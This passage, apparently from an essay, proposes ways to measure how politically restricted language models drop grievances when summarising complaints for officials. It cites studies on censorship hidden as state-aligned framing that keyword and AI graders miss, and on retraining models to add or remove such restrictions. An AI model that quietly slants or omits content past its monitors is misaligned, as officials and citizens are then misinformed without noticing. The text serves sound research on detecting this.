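Some officials have taken the risk before. The Bulgarian pollsters told their leaders that 92 per cent approval couldn't be true, but measuring opinion was their job. An official who consults a candid model on his own initiative can't give that excuse. The Guidelines also require departments to verify their users' identities. If a clerk in Zhao's county asked the office assistant where the 1.2 million yuan went, the question would be in the county's logs, where Zhao might be able to read it.

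## How the loss of knowledge could be measured

Outsiders can measure much of what happens between a villager's grievance and an official's decision, although they can't read the logs in Zhao's county or find out what a governor believes.

*Recall* is the share of the grievances in a set of complaints that a summary still contains. If callers report 40 different problems and the summary mentions 30, recall is 75 per cent. Researchers can measure an official's knowledge of public opinion by the gap between his estimate and the truth. If he thinks 80 per cent of residents trust the county government and only 60 per cent do, he is wrong by 20 points. Researchers can test citizens with factual questions, and should also ask how sure they are, because someone who is confidently wrong is worse off than someone who knows she doesn't know. For decisions, they can add up the harm from mistakes, as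 in the earlier example of a ruler deciding which counties to inspect. Mutual information would combine several of these measures, but calculating it would require knowing the true level of discontent in many counties.

| Design | Comparison | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling models | Two versions of one open-weight model, with and without political restrictions, summarise the same complaints | Recall | The versions may also differ in skill |
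| New rule | Models that must follow the rule and models that needn't, before and after it starts | Change in recall or accuracy | Other things change at the same time |
| Random assignment | Citizens or trained analysts who use different models | Knowledge, forecasts, decisions | Volunteers are not officials |
| Opinion check | Officials' estimates and the results of list experiments | Size of the officials' error | List experiments have errors of their own |

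### Two versions of one model

Anyone can retrain a copy of an open-weight model and compare it with the original. This isolates the effect of politics better than comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT, because those come from different companies and differ in many other ways. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how outside groups altered DeepSeek-R1, some by training it on factual answers to questions it had avoided, others by editing the weights most closely linked to the restrictions. Two American companies have published retrained versions, Perplexity's *R1 1776* and Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*.

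A researcher could write 200 politically sensitive complaints, such as the accusation that Zhao kept the villagers' compensation, and 200 neutral ones, such as a complaint that a builder kept a customer's deposit. Each neutral complaint would match a sensitive one in length, tone and the number of names and sums in it. The original model and its retrained sibling would summarise the same mixed batches. Graders who didn't know which version had written a summary would then check which grievances it still contained. The results might look like this, though all the figures are invented:

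| Complaints | Recall without restrictions | Recall with restrictions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Neutral | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

The restricted version is slightly worse at summarising anything, which accounts for the 2 points. The loss specific to politics is the rest:

(85 − 55) − (90 − 88) = 28 percentage points.

The restricted version keeps 110 of the 200 sensitive complaints, and its sibling keeps 170. General weakness explains about 4 of this difference of 60, and politics explains the other 56. If each complaint counts as an independent case, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With only 20 complaints of each kind, the margin would be about 33 points, and chance could explain the whole difference.

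The neutral complaints are needed because models lose information even when no political rule applies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from Americans about technology, social media and public policy, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. *DOCKET* (2026) compares the points people make about proposed American regulations with the points models make. Procedure accounted for 60 per cent of the models' claims and 16 per cent of people's, and the models made almost no claims from personal experience. A villager's complaint is mostly personal experience, so a model could easily leave it out of a summary without any censorship. The neutral complaints should also be as rare in each batch as the sensitive ones, since summaries tend to drop whatever is unusual.

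Graders need to check for each grievance separately, because a similarity score could fail to detect that some are missing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites research showing that a summary can leave out minority opinions and still closely resemble the source in overall meaning.

Yang and colleagues have calculated a difference of this kind for models that describe images. On sensitive images, the Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 18.4 per cent of the time and the other models 5.9 per cent. On harmless images, the rates were 3.5 and 0.4 per cent. The gap was about 9 points larger on sensitive images. But the models came from different companies and were not sibling models. Also, when a second AI model graded the same answers, the 9-point difference fell to 4.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

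The closest existing test of summaries goes against the hypothesis. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 questions that DeepSeek-R1 avoided but other models answered. They then asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no evidence of censorship in either task. R1 apparently avoided these subjects when asked about them directly but not when given a text to process, which is how a complaint hotline uses a model.

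This result is serious but not conclusive. Naseh and colleagues didn't report how many facts each summary kept, so R1 may have softened some articles without anyone noticing. GPT-4o had first translated the Chinese articles into English, whereas a hotline would work in Chinese. Naseh and colleagues also ran R1 themselves, and companies' own services can be stricter. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,000 questions when they ran it locally, but the web version was much more restrictive. Dai and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service and found that it often refused even to repeat a page about a subject sensitive in China. A full test would use Chinese complaints, count the facts each summary keeps, and include the services that offices use.

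Retraining can also change a model's skill. Perplexity reports that its version matched the original in maths and reasoning, but Microsoft, which was presenting a rival version, found Perplexity's markedly worse on a Chinese-language maths test. Naseh and colleagues examined one answer in which Perplexity's model wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. Graders should count invented grievances as well as missing ones, because both misinform officials.

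Researchers could reduce this problem by adding restrictions instead of removing them. Naseh and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on the same 1,000 reasoning examples, and added restricted answers about Taiwan to the training data for some copies. Thirty of these answers were enough to make a copy avoid 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its maths and science scores. A copy trained with the restricted answers is therefore almost identical in other respects to one trained without them. However, these artificial restrictions may not resemble a company's real ones.

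Sibling models also share their pretraining, so comparing them measures only the loss that later training adds. If censored text has left both versions ignorant of how land disputes usually go, both will miss the same details and that loss won't appear in the 28 points.

### Before and after a new rule

When a government introduces a rule, researchers can compare changes in the models that must follow it with changes in other models over the same period. They would give all the models the same questions and complaints every two weeks, starting well before the rule takes effect. If recall of sensitive complaints fell from 80 to 65 per cent in the models that had to follow the rule, and from 82 to 79 per cent in the others (these figures are invented too), the estimated effect would be 12 percentage points, since the other 3 points of the decline would probably have happened without the rule.

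This reasoning assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but it is easier to believe if the groups changed by similar amounts in the months before it took effect.

The monitoring system that Dai and colleagues built already does the repeated testing for several models, on 421 topics. It detected changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion pills, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue anyone who sends the pills by mail. Dai and colleagues treat such coincidences as leads to investigate. Without a comparison group of models that the event couldn't have affected, the timing is only weak evidence that the event caused the change.

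Russia offers the next good opportunity. Its requirements for "sovereign" and "national" models apply from March 2027, so a researcher who started now could still collect models' answers from before that date. But developers have known about the law since July 2026 and may have already adapted, so its effect would look smaller than it is. Developers also choose whether to seek either status, and those that do may already have been closer to official views.

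Researchers can measure how open-weight models have changed because old versions remain available. Yang and colleagues tested four successive Qwen models. State-aligned framing rose from 4.8 per cent of answers in the oldest to 33 per cent in the newest, while open refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 per cent. Anyone who tracked only refusals would have concluded that the restrictions had eased by half. But they had no comparable series of models from a company outside China, so a rule requiring official values is only one possible explanation for the rise in state-aligned framing.

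Other things usually change around the time a rule takes effect. China's national standard took effect in November 2025 and a large enforcement campaign began the following April, while companies kept releasing new models. If a study found a change in May 2026, it would be hard to tell which of these caused it.

### Giving people different models

A model can lose information without leaving its readers less informed if they notice the gap or find the facts elsewhere. To find out whether they do, researchers could randomly assign citizens to use a restricted model, the same model without the restrictions, or no chatbot for a month, and then test what they know about land law, local events and national politics. Random assignment should largely cancel out other differences between the groups. Chen and Yang's experiment with Beijing students used a similar design but varied access to foreign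 websites. The group without a chatbot matters because a restricted model could leave people less informed than the unrestricted one would, but better informed than having no chatbot.

Trained analysts could stand in for officials. Each would receive complaints from 20 invented counties, 6 of them seriously discontented, and use a model's summaries to decide which counties to inspect. As before, each inspection counts as a loss of 1 unit and each discontented county missed as a loss of 5. Suppose an analyst with the unrestricted model inspects 8 counties and finds 5 of the 6 discontented ones. She loses 8 units plus 5, or 13. An analyst with the restricted model inspects 6 counties but finds only 2 of the discontented ones, so he loses 6 plus 20, or 26. He would have lost only 20 by inspecting every county without reading anything, so in this example the restricted summaries are worse than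 none.

Analysts could also forecast real events, such as whether a city will see a strike in the next three months. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. If the strike happens, a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 and one of 10 per cent scores 0.81. Because the events have not happened yet, their outcomes cannot be in any model's training text.

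Researchers should warn half of the analysts using the restricted model that it tends to omit land disputes. If the warned analysts then do as well as those with the unrestricted model, officials who know about the restrictions could correct for them. If the warned analysts know something is missing but still can't tell which counties are affected, a warning won't be enough.

The analysts would be volunteers, though, with no superior to please and no career at stake, so they would probably report bad news more readily than a county official. The experiment could therefore show how a model affects someone who wants to know the truth, but not how it affects people inside a bureaucracy. Participants may also consult other models in their own time, which would make the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

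### Asking people without exposing them

Checking an official's estimate of public opinion requires knowing what the public really thinks, but people who fear punishment may not tell a pollster. A *list experiment* lets them answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless items and says how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive item. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts is the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

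Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Is Putin’s Popularity (Still) Real?* with a survey of Russians from January 2015. Respondents who saw the names of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. Those who saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin's supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent who said so when asked directly.

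*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) used the method in an online survey of 1,602 people in China between April and June 2018, shortly after the country removed the term limit on its presidency. One group reported how many of the following they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group's list also included the central government, and a third group's included their local government instead. Including drug users helps protect respondents, because someone who trusted everyone on the list would reveal her answer about the government, and few people trust drug users. The survey used a separate pair of lists for a question about the term limit.

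| Question | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed according to the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
| Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 points |
| Support for removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 points |

The direct figure for the term limit excludes people who chose a neutral answer. Given the margins of error, support for removing the limit and distrust of local government could each have been slightly above half. Still, an official who relied on ordinary polls would apparently have had a fairly accurate picture of trust in local government but a poor one of support for removing the limit.

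To apply this to language models, researchers would need estimates of public opinion from offices that use a restricted model and from offices that don't. They would then run list experiments in the same places. If offices with the restricted model overestimated trust in the county government by 15 points on average and the others by 9, the model might account for the 6-point difference. But the model might have no effect if nervous officials are quicker to adopt restricted models and also slower to report bad news.

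List experiments are imprecise because people's answers about the harmless items vary too. With about 1,600 respondents, the true figure for Putin could have been from 70 to 91 per cent, while the margin of error on the direct question was less than 2 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents, so a margin of 2.5 points would take more than 25,000. Detecting a 6-point error in each of several counties would take a sample that large in every county.

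The list format itself can also lower the estimates. Frye and colleagues tested for this with *placebo lists*, which include someone Russians could safely say they did or didn't support. In 2015, the list estimate of support for the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro was 9 points lower than the estimate from direct questions. The gap was much wider when they repeated the work in 2020 and 2021. Castro's support was 56 per cent in direct questions but 34 per cent in the list, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's was 61 per cent and 39 per cent. Few Russians can have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro, so respondents were probably undercounting when lists got longer. Putin's list estimates were lower by similar amounts, and without the placebo lists a researcher might have attributed the whole difference to fear.

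Undercounting may also explain part of the Chinese results, though probably not all. The questions about the two levels of government used the same list, but the difference was 13.7 points for one level and 5.3 for the other. If the format lowered both equally, it could account for at most about 5 of the 13.7 points. But Frye and colleagues warn that undercounting may vary between items.

Results from China also vary between studies. Nicholson and Huang cite one study that found people overstated their trust by 4 points in face-to-face interviews and another that found they overstated it by 28 points online. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports 16 to 22 points across four measures of support, with more self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. An official could therefore seem well informed when judged against one study and badly misinformed when judged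 against another. Simulated respondents can't replace real ones, because the models that produce them can do worse than random guessing.

### What could distort the measurements

Chinese and American models also differ in their training text, their design and their developers' skill, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a law. The result can also depend on how the models are grouped. Liu and colleagues found an extra gap of about 18 points for harmful political requests, but it fell to 13 when they counted one small Qwen model as Chinese instead of placing it in a separate group of open-weight models. Comparing sibling models avoids most of this problem, as does comparing answers to requests that differ only in the country they name.

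The test material can also skew the results. Naseh and colleagues found that an OpenAI model also refused about 83 per cent of an existing set of questions meant to reveal Chinese censorship, largely because many of the questions were harmful. Similarly, a complaint that threatens to burn down the county office would be a poor test, because a model might refuse it over the threat rather than the criticism.

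Counting only open refusals misses most of the restrictions. When R1 avoided a question in the study by Naseh and colleagues, it gave a standard statement favourable to China 97 per cent of the time and openly refused 3 per cent of the time. A program that searches for typical words of refusal would count nearly all of those statements as helpful answers. Yang and colleagues tried such a search on their own data, and it caught 73 per cent of refusals but under 5 per cent of state-aligned framing.

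AI graders do better than a word search, but the two that Yang and colleagues used still missed more than half of the answers that human experts considered state-aligned. Suppose that 40 per cent of one model's answers are slanted and 20 per cent of another's, and a grader catches 44 per cent of the slanted answers from each. It will report about 18 and 9 per cent, so the first model will still look twice as slanted, but the difference will shrink from 20 points to 9. The error is worse if the grader was trained on the same state media as the model it is grading, because it may then classify the official account as neutral and miss more of one model's slant than the other's. Using human graders doesn't completely solve the problem either, because the experts agreed with one another far less about framing than about refusals.

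If researchers use complaints written for the test, graders need less political judgement, because they only have to check whether the summary contains Zhao's name, the 1.2 million yuan and the 23 households. To measure subtler losses, researchers could follow *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* and ask people to write down their own opinion before they rate how well a summary captures it. In that study, the correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

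Access is the hardest obstacle to remove. As Liu and colleagues point out, researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a model's refusal sees it. No outsider can put test complaints through a Chinese county's system or read its standing instructions. The central government could do both. It could have people phone in 100 invented complaints with known details, then check how many reached the provincial capital and what the clerks had left out. Whether the government would want or publish the results is unclear.

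Some of this research could also hurt the people who take part. A list experiment hides a person's answer from the interviewer, but not the fact that she took the survey. Someone who spends a month asking a Chinese chatbot about land disputes leaves a record under her name, and a researcher who pastes villagers' real complaints into a company's service gives the company their names. It is much safer to invent complaints, run models on the researchers' own computers, or recruit participants outside China, but each of these makes the experiment less realistic.

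### Results that would count against the hypothesis

If restricted models and their siblings left out sensitive and neutral complaints at the same rate, the restrictions would not be removing grievances from summaries. This result would be most convincing if it held in Chinese, for several companies' models, and on the services that offices use. The finding by Naseh and colleagues is some evidence for this.

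A finding of no difference also has to be precise. If the estimated loss is zero with a margin of 10 points, the study could easily have missed a real loss of 8 points. Researchers should decide beforehand the smallest loss that would matter. At the recall rates in the invented example, they would need nearly 900 complaints of each kind to reduce the margin to 5 points.

The other designs could produce contrary evidence too:

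- If models changed equally whether or not a new rule applied to them, or had already drifted apart before anyone proposed it, the rule probably didn't cause the loss.
- If analysts inspected the right counties whichever model they used, the missing information didn't matter to their decisions. If only the warned analysts did, officials could recover from the loss by learning what their model leaves out.
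- If offices with restricted models estimated public opinion as accurately as other offices, they would presumably be getting the information in some other way.

A comparison with human clerks could go against the hypothesis even if all of these comparisons supported it. Comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one measures how much information is lost to the political restrictions, but most offices are replacing a clerk, not an unrestricted model. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture passed on only 22 per cent of the complaints that accused the prefecture itself. If a restricted model kept 55 per cent of sensitive complaints, as in the invented example, the political restrictions would account for a loss of 28 percentage points, but the province would still learn more than it did from that department. Any test should therefore give human clerks the same complaints.
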